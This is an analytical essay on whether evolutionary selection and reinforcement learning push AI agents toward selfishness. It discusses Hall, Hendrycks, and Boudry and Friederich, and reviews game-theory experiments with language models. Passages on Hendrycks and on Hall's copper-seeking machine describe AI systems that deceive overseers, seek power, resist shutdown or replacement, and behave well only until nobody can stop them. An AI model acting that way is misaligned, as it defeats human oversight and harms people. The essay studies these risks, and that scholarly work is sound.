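Philip Kitcher argues in *The Ethical Project* (2011) that the order of events helps to settle what ethics is. He thinks that human ancestors cared about one another enough to live in groups, as chimpanzees do, but not enough to live in them comfortably. They often ignored what their companions wanted, and Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures. The lapses led to quarrels, and the animals had to spend a great deal of time making peace.

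In time, humans became able to follow commands, at first perhaps mainly from fear of punishment. Members of small bands began to discuss how to live together and to agree on rules, which they taught to their children. Kitcher describes ethics as a kind of technology that people invented to remedy altruism failures. A change in the rules counts as progress when the new rules remedy these failures better, and moral truths are the rules that would last through progressive changes. He doesn't posit moral facts that existed before people had the problem, so Street's dilemma does not arise for him.

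This history requires both some selfish behaviour and some altruism before ethics. Wholly selfish apes could not have lived in such groups, and wholly altruistic ones would have had nothing for ethics to remedy. Kitcher's account therefore fits Hall's ladder only if creatures on the early rungs already care about each other to some extent. Historical evidence could also refute Kitcher's account in a way that it could not refute Street's argument. If the first norms served mainly to coordinate hunting, or to keep powerful individuals in charge, Kitcher would be wrong about what ethics was originally for. The evidence to settle this is thin, and Cofnas regards all such histories as accounts of how morality could have arisen.

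Kitcher also has to explain why the original purpose of ethics should matter to anyone now. As Huxley said, knowing where a tendency came from doesn't make it good, and that seems as true of rules as of instincts. Kitcher answers that the original problem remains, because people still ignore one another's needs, now on a global scale. That is a good reason to want rules that remedy altruism failures, but it would be just as good if Kitcher were wrong about how the first rules arose.

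## Whether selection would make artificial agents selfish

Engineers decide which AI systems to copy, change or scrap, whereas nobody decided which human ancestors would have children. Whether selection makes these systems selfish depends largely on how long people keep that control and how well they use it.

### Hall's case for building in a conscience

In the 2006 lecture, Hall begins with engines. Engineers keep the changes that make an engine work better and drop the rest, so engines evolve only in directions that engineers want. He expects this to change once AI systems help design their successors. A system that wants its own ideas in the next generation will have an advantage over one that passes on whatever people think is good, so selection will favour self-interest.

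In his 2000 essay, Hall predicts that such machines would eventually become moral, but that most AI societies would die out along the way because their members spent too much time fighting each other. The few that happened to acquire sound moral rules would prosper. To avoid this waste, he wants people to build consciences into machines from the start. Waiting might also not work, because the process needs many separate societies, so that some can fail while others survive. AI systems that share one internet might form a single society, with no better-behaved neighbour to replace it if it failed.

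By 2007 Hall had a more definite plan. He thinks children start out selfish in case they grow up somewhere nasty, but that people can build machines that start out nice and learn selfishness and revenge only if the situation demands it. He assumes there will be selfish machines too, because armies want machines that obey orders and companies want machines that make money.

Hall also rejects programming machines to treat humans as a special case. He argues that machines cleverer than people would find loopholes in the rules or rewrite them, so their ethics has to be as valuable to them as it is to us. His position therefore depends heavily on the claim that moral behavior benefits the agent.

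### Traits that might survive redesign

A built-in conscience is of little use if the machine later removes it. Hall pictures an AI with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a utility function, which ranks those results. The AI can improve its world model by checking its predictions against what happens. It has no similar check on its utility function, because it can judge a new one only by the old one.

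A machine that wants to help people would see losing that wish as a change for the worse, so it might try to keep it. But as the machine learns, the concepts that define its goals may no longer fit its understanding of the world. For example, a machine built to protect people might have to decide whether a computer copy of someone's mind is a person, and its original goal might not give an answer.

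Hall answers by looking for traits that a machine would keep however much it redesigned itself. He lists a love of knowledge, self-interest, the ability to guarantee one's trustworthiness and a long planning horizon. He illustrates the last with early chess programs, which would take a pawn with the queen because they didn't look ahead to the next move, on which they would lose the queen. A machine that looks further ahead will expect other intelligent machines to discover its cheating, so it will have reason to stay honest.

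These traits may well survive because they help with almost any goal, but for the same reason they don't determine the goal. A machine that wanted to own all the world's copper would also value knowledge and foresight, and it would value a good reputation for as long as it needed trading partners. With enough foresight, it might even behave well until nobody could stop it. Hall defends self-interest by arguing that a community can reward or punish a self-interested member, but this is true only if the community is strong enough. The traits on his list therefore give machines a reason to keep bargains with near equals, but no reason to care about anyone.

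### Nice machines among selfish ones

The plan to start machines nice also seems to conflict with the moral ladder. Hall says that later, nicer strategies would be "eaten alive" in earlier populations, and the first conscientious machines would be in that position if they had to live among ruthless corporate and military ones.

The conflict is much smaller if the machines retaliate. A machine that starts out cooperating and learns to retaliate against defectors is close to tit for tat (TFT), which loses very little to them. The faster the machine learns, the less it loses. Suppose it plays ten rounds with the usual payoffs, and cooperates with a defector for k rounds before it starts to defect. It scores 10 − k against the defector and 30 with its own kind. A small group of such machines does better than the surrounding defectors if more than k/(20 + k) of its members' meetings are with each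 other. This threshold is 1/21 for TFT, which retaliates after one round, 1/5 for a machine that takes five rounds, and 1/3 for one that never learns.

Clustering should be fairly easy to arrange for software. A developer could release a thousand copies of a nice program at once and have them deal mainly with each other. Hall expects nice machines to seek each other out in any case, and suggests that a machine could prove its good intentions by publishing the source code of its utility function. If such proofs worked, nice machines could refuse to deal with anyone else, and even unconditional cooperators would be safe.

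But a cheat could publish another machine's utility function, so other machines would need to verify that the published code is the code it runs. This is harder with today's deep learning systems, because they have no separate utility function to publish. Any dispositions they have are spread across billions of numbers, which engineers cannot read as they would read source code.

Hall's two claims are therefore compatible if nice machines retaliate promptly and can find and recognise each other, but not if "nice" means helpful to everyone, however they behave. The 2007 plan also does not fit well with his 2006 advice that a machine should be just a little nicer than everybody else. A machine that followed this advice would behave badly when those around it did, even if it could do better by joining a small group of much nicer machines.

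### Voss's objections

Peter Voss criticized the 2000 essay on other grounds. In the Foresight Institute's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, he accuses Hall of shifting definitions, confusing description with prescription, and dismissing the possibility that people could reason their way to a morality. He also thinks Hall wrongly condemns self-interest and common sense and neglects the importance of intelligence and consciousness to morality.

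Voss's best objection is that Hall never clearly defines or justifies his theory's underlying goal, which Voss calls "group dynamism". Hall says that moral codes evolved because they made societies more numerous, enviable and militarily powerful, and he identifies the general good with a society's fitness or dynamism. Those advantages may explain why a code spread, but they are a poor reason to call it good, since a society of machines that pushed humans aside and filled the planet would also rate very highly on fitness or dynamism.

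His complaints about self-interest and intelligence apply less to Hall's later texts. By 2007, Hall was treating enlightened self-interest as a stabilising influence and arguing that people have become better mainly because they have become smarter. The worry about dynamism remains, because Hall still relies on evolutionary success to keep machines moral.

### Hendrycks's argument that selfish systems will spread

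Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety shares Hall's expectation that selection will favour self-interest in machines, but not his hopes for what comes next. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that most of the selection will come from competition between companies and between armies, whatever individual developers intend.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can and can also break the law, so it will usually make more money. Other companies then copy it or lose business. Agents are also harder to switch off once they have become part of a company's daily operations. Hendrycks expects that, after many rounds of this competition, the most widespread agents will be those that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves.

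He calls such agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whatever their motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI that puts many people out of work as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. That definition would also cover the combine harvester, which replaced many farm workers. Such a broad definition makes it easy to predict that selfish AI will spread, but the prediction is alarming only if it covers narrower traits, such as deceiving overseers or resisting shutdown.

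Hendrycks accepts that selection can favour cooperation, but he argues that the usual mechanisms would lead AI systems to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Reciprocity requires both sides to have something to offer, which is why people seldom cooperate with ravens. Kinship would not help either, because we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Identical copies of a program, by contrast, have a relatedness of 1, so Hamilton's rule favours helping a copy whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. (Hendrycks states the rule the wrong way round, but his point about kinship still holds.) AI-only groups would also outcompete mixed groups once humans had nothing useful to add.

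Hendrycks also doesn't want to rely on intelligent machines discovering morality for themselves. That would work only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the machines acted on them. He thinks each condition could hold, but that it would be foolish to count on all three.

If he is right, Hall's ladder could work perfectly among machines and still be a disaster for people, because the conscientious machines would find each other, form honest societies and treat humans much as humans treat cows.

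### Breeders and blind selection

Hendrycks bases his case on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet all three. They reply that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, which they consider decisive for what evolves.

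Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. But for many breeds, people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so meekness and obedience spread instead. Hendrycks deliberately ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it makes no difference to whether selection occurs. But it does affect whether we should expect selfishness, because breeders select for the traits they want.

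Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats only half meet this test, because they choose their own mates. AI systems easily met it when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal machines.

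An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to the worry about deliberate scheming, but selection can also favour deceptive behaviour in a system with no plan to deceive. If developers reward answers that look right to them, they will sometimes reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Breeders can select only for what they can detect. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin making much the same point, that man can act only on "external and visible characters".

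How much this matters depends on how often overseers catch the fault. Suppose a hidden fault makes a system spread 10 per cent faster than sound ones in each generation, and overseers find and scrap a fraction d of the faulty systems. The fault becomes more common if 1.1 × (1 − d) is greater than 1, which happens when d is below about 9 per cent. If overseers catch 5 per cent, the ratio of faulty to sound systems doubles in about 16 generations. If they catch 20 per cent, it falls by 12 per cent each generation. These figures are invented, but they suggest that overseers need to catch only enough faulty systems to cancel the fault's advantage.

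Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, partly because of strict regulation.

The comparison with airlines works best for AI systems that harm their own users, because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers. When an AI agent breaks the law to make its owner richer, other people suffer, and the owner has an incentive to keep the agent unless someone imposes a penalty. Hendrycks worries about this case. Boudry and Friederich rely on regulation and liability to deal with it, but they admit that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because it has so many uses and engineers do not fully understand how it works.

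They think people can guide selection despite this opacity, as breeders did with crops and animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about DNA. Their example is only partly comforting, because potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' organisation, says the comparison is also limited because nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than humans.

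Boudry and Friederich expect much the same outcome as Hendrycks in one case, where AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. But they doubt that this would last, because very intelligent machines would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Such planning would not guarantee that the machines were kind to humans. In *The Selfish Machine*, his own summary of the paper, Boudry says that Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than he is, so the argument evidently doesn't settle how dangerous AI is overall.

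### Which conditions hold in 2026

The dispute revived in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments outside human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think AI agents "may soon" meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution, and Müller warns that evolving systems would be particularly hard to control. They think the danger could arrive well before human-level intelligence, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence.

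There is plenty of variation among AI systems. Every new model adds to it, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* observes, and researchers also create it on purpose. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes programs that vary the instructions given to language models and keep the best versions. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs that rediscovered basic ideas of machine learning. Copying errors add almost no variation because computers copy so accurately. A program that merely copied itself across the internet would produce identical copies, with no differences for selection to act on. This is why most computer viruses don't evolve.

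Hendrycks's condition for inheritance is only that each generation resemble the last in some way, and AI systems certainly meet it because developers reuse code, data and designs. But selfishness can build up over generations only if selfishness itself is inherited. Animal breeders predict the change in the next generation by multiplying the parents' difference from the average by the trait's heritability. If the AI systems that developers choose to build on are 10 points more deceptive than average on some scale, and nine tenths of that difference carries over, the next generation will be 9 points more deceptive. If fresh training erases all but a tenth of the difference, the increase will be 1 point. Training new systems on text written by old ones could raise the share that carries over. So could letting agents pass on what they have learned, which Hall expected AI systems to do, much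 as bacteria exchange genes.

Some systems spread faster than others, though it is not always clear whether to count copies of a model or later systems that share its design. A popular model may run on thousands of machines until its developer replaces it with a better one that keeps much of its design. A system that resisted replacement would keep itself running, but this would spread the trait only if later systems were modeled on that one. Hendrycks's argument about self-preservation therefore also has to assume that the surviving system is copied or imitated.

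Lewontin's conditions do not cover who controls reproduction. As of October 2026, people still made most of the important choices about which systems to train, release and withdraw. Control is looser when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, because nobody can then recall it. Even so, the people who modify it act somewhat like breeders, with thousands of different aims. The evolutionary methods that The Brighter Side of News describes also work mostly within tests that developers have set.

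AI systems now help to design other AI systems, which Hall expected to be the turning point. But Hall combined this condition with another, that the systems wish to promote their own ideas. A system can do much of the design work without any such wish, and people may go on judging the results. Selection would favour the wish only if systems that had it could influence which designs survived.

Boudry replied to the biologists in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He welcomed their distinction, which closely resembles his own, but thought AI was further from the ecosystem scenario than they suggested. According to prior probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, he also published a response in July in the journal where their paper had appeared. He seems to have the stronger argument about conditions in 2026, but Müller and his colleagues were mostly writing about what might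 come next. Boudry himself gives a reason to take them seriously, which is that things that evolve are hard to get rid of. Smallpox is still the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated.

### Whether the same pressures favour cooperation

Selection could also work against selfishness. Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects the systems that serve people slightly better to multiply in each generation. Hall similarly says that a machine's drive to reproduce may amount to no more than being useful, so that people buy more of it. As long as people are the customers, what helps a machine spread often benefits them too.

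Hall also thinks that machines will have better reasons to cooperate than humans do. They could keep track of far more partners, and a machine that expects to live indefinitely cannot expect to die before anyone discovers its crimes. Hall argues that even very capable machines would gain by trading with people, because of comparative advantage. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You spend an eight-hour day making 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all of them. The trade saves you half an hour of work and saves Joe four hours.

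The example shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but it doesn't compare trading with taking his workshop. If you are a machine that can run a copy of yourself there, the copy makes 64 widgets a day, while the half-hour you save by trading is worth only four. Hall himself states the premise for this objection in the same chapter, when he says that an agent usually serves its goals better by using a resource than by leaving it to someone with different goals.

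Trade is the better choice only if the machine would lose more than it gained by seizing the workshop, for instance because the police or other machines would punish it. Hall recognises that this may not hold. He warns that AI systems may differ in ability far more than humans do, and that an early lead in acquiring resources could remove the pressure to return favours.

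## Experiments on selfish and cooperative behaviour in artificial agents

Reinforcement learning, like selection, could make artificial agents selfish. Many AI systems learn this way. They try out actions, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Researchers can have two such agents learn to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and see whether selfishness comes before cooperation.

### Why independent learners defect

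An independent learner treats the other player as part of its surroundings. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If both players begin with random moves, each does better by defecting, as Axelrod's random strategies did, because its partner does not respond to its moves. Training therefore makes both defect more often, and their average score falls from half a point a round to 0.

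Cooperating can raise a learner's score only if its partner responds to it. In this game, the learner loses 1 point by cooperating now, and the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 2. Over these two rounds, cooperating raises the learner's score if it makes the partner more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A TFT player easily meets this condition, but a partner that moves at random does not respond at all. Two agents that start by moving at random therefore tend to stop cooperating before either has learned to reciprocate. Axelrod's populations had 20 members, so a few reciprocators could survive the early defection and multiply, whereas a pair of learners has no other members that could do this.

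### Agents that influence each other's learning

A learning partner does respond, but more slowly. If cooperating starts to bring the partner more reward than defecting, training will make it cooperate more. An agent can therefore choose its moves partly to influence what its partner learns.

Researchers have used two methods to make agents account for how they affect a partner's learning. In the first, the agent calculates how its moves will change the partner's next training step, which requires assumptions about how the partner learns. In the second, researchers train the agent on its total reward over many of the partner's training steps, which requires one player to learn slowly while the other learns fast.

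Extortion is the agent's most profitable use of this influence against a simple learner, because the agent can teach the learner to accept the smaller share of the gain. When two agents try to extort each other, each gives the other a reason to cooperate, and both become more cooperative.

Weis and colleagues got the same result without either device. Their agents remembered everything that had happened in each 100-round game. They played half their games against another learner and half against simple players with fixed, randomly chosen chances of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from its moves and adjust during the game. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both learning methods the researchers tried.

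Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. So did agents that knew from the start whether they faced a learner or a simple player, and how the simple player would behave. According to Weis and colleagues, this is because agents with this information do not need to adapt during the game, so their partners cannot influence them in the same way. This result counts slightly against Hall's expectation that machines will cooperate more easily once they can identify each other. But Hall wants machines to publish their goals, whereas these agents knew only that the other player was a learner.

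The researchers also trained agents in stages to examine the process more closely. An agent trained only against the simple players learned to adapt to each of them within a game. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. Two of these extortioners then trained against each other and moved towards cooperation. With one of the learning methods, however, some pairs later went back to defecting.

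In the staged version, the researchers arranged for exploitation to come before cooperation, so the ordinary training runs are better evidence. Partway through those runs, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and became more cooperative as it went on. But an extortioner cooperates some of the time, so it is less selfish than ALLD. The sequence also depended on the simple players, whose random behaviour gave the learners a reason to adapt.

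### Language models and step-by-step reasoning

Language models do not start from random behaviour. Developers first train them to predict human-written text, which includes discussions of games like these, and then usually adjust them using human feedback.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested models in a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or put them into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the players. A player who contributes gets back only 50 points from their own contribution, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200.

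OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning, it contributed in about a third of them. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect. Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with related ones that developers had designed to reason before answering:

| Developer | Contributions in 100 trials, ordinary model | Contributions in 100 trials, reasoning model |
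|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (the same model with extended thinking) |

In all four families, the reasoning models cooperated less, but the size of the difference varied greatly. In a game that players expect to play once, keeping the points always earns more, so the reasoning models may simply have been better at working this out. However, the instructions did not tell them to earn as much as possible. In one trial that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o's plan for its reasoning ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, so the model apparently treated this as the aim.

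Groups of four also played the game for ten rounds, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, the share of players contributing fell from 57.5 per cent to below half.

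*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. It also chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other and a group where they could not. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment with a similar design. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4.

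All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, but making a reasoning model think for longer does not seem to make it more selfish. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

Groups of o1-mini contributed less and less over time until they contributed nothing, so what cooperation they had came before the defection.

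### Whether newer models behave the same

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models, most of them newer than those in the 2025 studies. In prisoner's dilemmas with a known length of ten rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent of moves for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent to 56.8 per cent over a few generations. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated on 48.4 per cent of moves.

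Affonso's figures cover two models both with and without extra reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated on 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 28.5 per cent, and its reasoning version on 26.5 per cent. These gaps are much smaller than the drop from 96 to 20 per cent between GPT-4o and o1, so the strong effect reported in early 2025 does not hold for reasoning models in general.

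Another study, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), tested newer reasoning models and found that these models responded strongly to their partners' behaviour. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Affonso found much the same in Claude Opus 4.6, which behaved much like TFT, cooperating 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. GPT-5 Nano was more like ALLD and hardly ever cooperated in either case.

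The models also differed in the last round of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but he allows that it may not have applied the reasoning that leads other models to defect at the end.

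A single cooperation rate is weak evidence that a model is cooperative or selfish, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate more with some partners than with others. Affonso tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies, and only once in each pairing, while the smaller models also played each other. The description of the game seems to matter at least as much as the partner. Li and Shirado found that Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 trials of a single prisoner's dilemma, whereas Affonso reports a rate of 8.3 per cent for the same model. Li and Shirado's models chose between giving points to a partner and keeping them, while Affonso's chose between two letters with payoffs attached. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but in Affonso's tests it cooperated only 14.3 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated.

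### Selection among language-model agents

A model that usually cooperates could still become rare if people copied whichever agents earned most. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes on this kind of selection. In each of ten generations, agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another. The best-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies with advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. Selection may not have caused these changes, because a model that rewrites a strategy may tend to make it more or less cooperative regardless of the scores.

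In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger populations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. In half of the requests they asked for a selfish strategy, or used a similar word, and in the other half they asked for one that served the group. They then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and type of request that had earned others more.

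After 2,000 generations, the result depended heavily on how many agents played together:

| Game | Share of group-serving strategies, groups of 4 | Share of group-serving strategies, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Using a shared resource | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, the players' combined earnings were also poor. In the public goods game, they were 4 per cent of the way from the worst possible total to the best.

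Part of the reason is that contributors got back less in larger groups. For each unit a player contributed to the public good, the group received two units to share, so the contributor got back half a unit in a group of four but only about a thirtieth of a unit in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then do very well. If half the users asked for group-serving strategies, this would happen in one in 16 groups of four, but practically never in groups of 64.

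The agents were anonymous and could not communicate, so they had no way to reward or avoid particular partners. *CoopEval* (2026) tested language models with mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts, repeated play and reputation. Selection among the models then raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to between 90 and 100 per cent. The small model Qwen-30B, for example, did second best in the initial mixture and second worst by the end. As in earlier models with unconditional cooperators, early success did not last once the population had changed.

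### A simulated hunter-gatherer society

Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, used language models to simulate people rather than players in an abstract game. Their agents gathered plants, hunted, had children, talked and shared food, and they could also rob or fight each other. Hunting was risky but safer with partners.

Each agent had one of four moral types, set by its instructions. Universal agents helped anyone and harmed nobody. Reciprocal agents helped those who treated others well, and kin-focused agents helped only relatives. Selfish agents helped nobody, including their own children. Every run began with two agents of each type, and children always inherited their parents' type.

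The researchers ran the simulation with plentiful food, scarce food, less time to talk before acting, and hidden moral types. A type counted as surviving if any of its members were alive at step 80, so several types could survive in one run:

| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
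| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All runs | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful. They accepted help from universal agents early on, gave little back, and used what they saved to support their own children. Once a family was large enough, its members could support each other. When agents' types were hidden, universal agents did best, apparently because nobody mistook them for enemies. Selfish agents did badly partly because they saw each other as rivals and sometimes attacked first.

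Four runs are too few to distinguish types that survived in two runs from types that survived in three. The selfish agents' poor results were more consistent, but the design contributed to them. Newborns had little energy and usually needed food from a parent, which selfish parents would not give. Selfish family lines would therefore have struggled even if they had treated strangers no worse than other agents did. No mammal could raise young without feeding them, so these agents are poor models of a selfish human ancestor.

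The results also changed between versions of the work. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) reported that selfish agents took over when interaction was costly. It showed single example runs with an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. In the later version, which used GPT-5-mini, selfish agents survived in only one of the four runs with less time to talk. Its ethics section still says that selfish agents may win under those conditions.

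This simulation shows which of the four types, as the researchers defined them, lasted longest in that environment. It cannot show which disposition evolved first, because all four types were present from the start and there was no mutation to turn one type into another.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Suppose several hundred AI agents worked together to attack a company that had done them no harm. They would be cooperating on a large scale, but concern for people outside the group, or respect for the rules that protect those people, would require the agents to refuse.

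The games in this section mostly don't test this distinction because only the players can gain or lose. A model could score highly in all of them and still help its partners rob somebody else. One of Li and Shirado's other tests comes closer to measuring a moral disposition. A model saw one player take points from another and could give up some of its own to punish the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. But a model that punishes theft in a game may be following a familiar pattern in human text, and might not object to a theft that benefited it.

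### What the starting point contributes

Reinforcement learners that begin at random tend to become selfish first, but they may not go on to cooperate. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, changing the training partners was enough to determine whether they did. Agents learned to cooperate only when they trained with varied partners they had to figure out for themselves.

Language models often moved in the opposite direction, from cooperation towards selfishness. GPT-4o started out cooperating and became less generous among partners that gave less, and groups of o1-mini cooperated for a while and then stopped. These models did not have to invent cooperation, because they were trained on text by people who already cooperated and wrote about it. Their behaviour is therefore not evidence that cooperation can evolve without a selfish stage, though it does show that an individual artificial agent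 can cooperate without first having been selfish.

Human text does not guarantee a cooperative start, however. GPT-5 Nano also learned from it, and defected almost every time from the first round.

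## Evidence on giving moral dispositions to trained systems

Researchers have tried several ways to give language models something like the conscience that Hall wanted people to build into machines. One experiment starts with a model that has already learned to be selfish, the outcome Hall hoped to avoid.

### Retraining a selfish player

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The rewards they used included these:

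| Type of reward | What the model receives for a move |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Rule-based | −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both players' payoffs |

The utilitarian reward removes the dilemma because cooperating always raises the players' combined payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players earn 6 between them if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. A model that learned this reward perfectly would therefore cooperate with everybody, including ALLD, and would do as badly among defectors as any other unconditional cooperator.

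The rule-based reward allows more kinds of play because it penalizes only defection against someone who has just cooperated. TFT and players who always cooperate never incur this penalty. Two players who always defect also avoid it, because neither ever cooperates. The penalty can therefore change a selfish player's behavior only if its partner sometimes cooperates.

Tennant and colleagues tested whether moral training can undo selfishness by training a model first on its own payoff, then on a moral reward. The model unlearned its selfish strategy "to some extent". When the researchers tried the trained models on four other simple games, some of the moral strategies carried over.

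Applying a strategy to a new game is difficult because the best move can change. In the stag hunt, a model that maximizes the total payoff should hunt hare if it is sure that its partner will, since two hares are worth 2 and hunting stag alone adds nothing to the partner's 1. A model that had only learned to pick the cooperative-looking option would wrongly hunt stag.

So a selfish stage need not be permanent in a language model. The model did not fully unlearn its selfishness, which gives some support to Hall's advice to start with the conscience. But the researchers introduced the selfish stage, and the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, so morality did not grow out of selfishness unaided.

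*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a different definition of a moral agent, taken from behavioural economics. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on choices calculated for two imaginary players, one that cares only about its own payoff and another that also gives a weight κ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does.

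Suppose the second player thinks its partner will cooperate with probability q in a single round. With the usual payoffs, its advantage from cooperating follows the same formula as that of cooperators under assortment, except that κ replaces the share of meetings with one's own type and q replaces the cooperators' share of the population. It cooperates with a partner it is sure will defect if κ is above 1/3, and with one it is sure will cooperate if κ is above 1/2. A designer who can set κ could therefore make an individual agent cooperate in single encounters, where selection produces cooperation only when cooperators tend to meet each other.

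### Judging well and acting well

A language model can reason well about right and wrong and still behave badly. It can also behave well in every test its developers think of, then stop doing so after further training or when a user pushes hard enough. Good moral judgement, good behaviour in tests and a lasting disposition therefore each need separate evidence.

Moral judgement seems comparatively easy to train. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models resolve dilemmas according to a chosen moral theory. The utilitarian and deontological (rule-based) models moved towards the intended theory even on unfamiliar kinds of dilemma. Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, was harder to teach. Utilitarianism and deontology often conflict, so the method can evidently teach a model to argue for either side, but that falls well short of making it care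 about the outcome.

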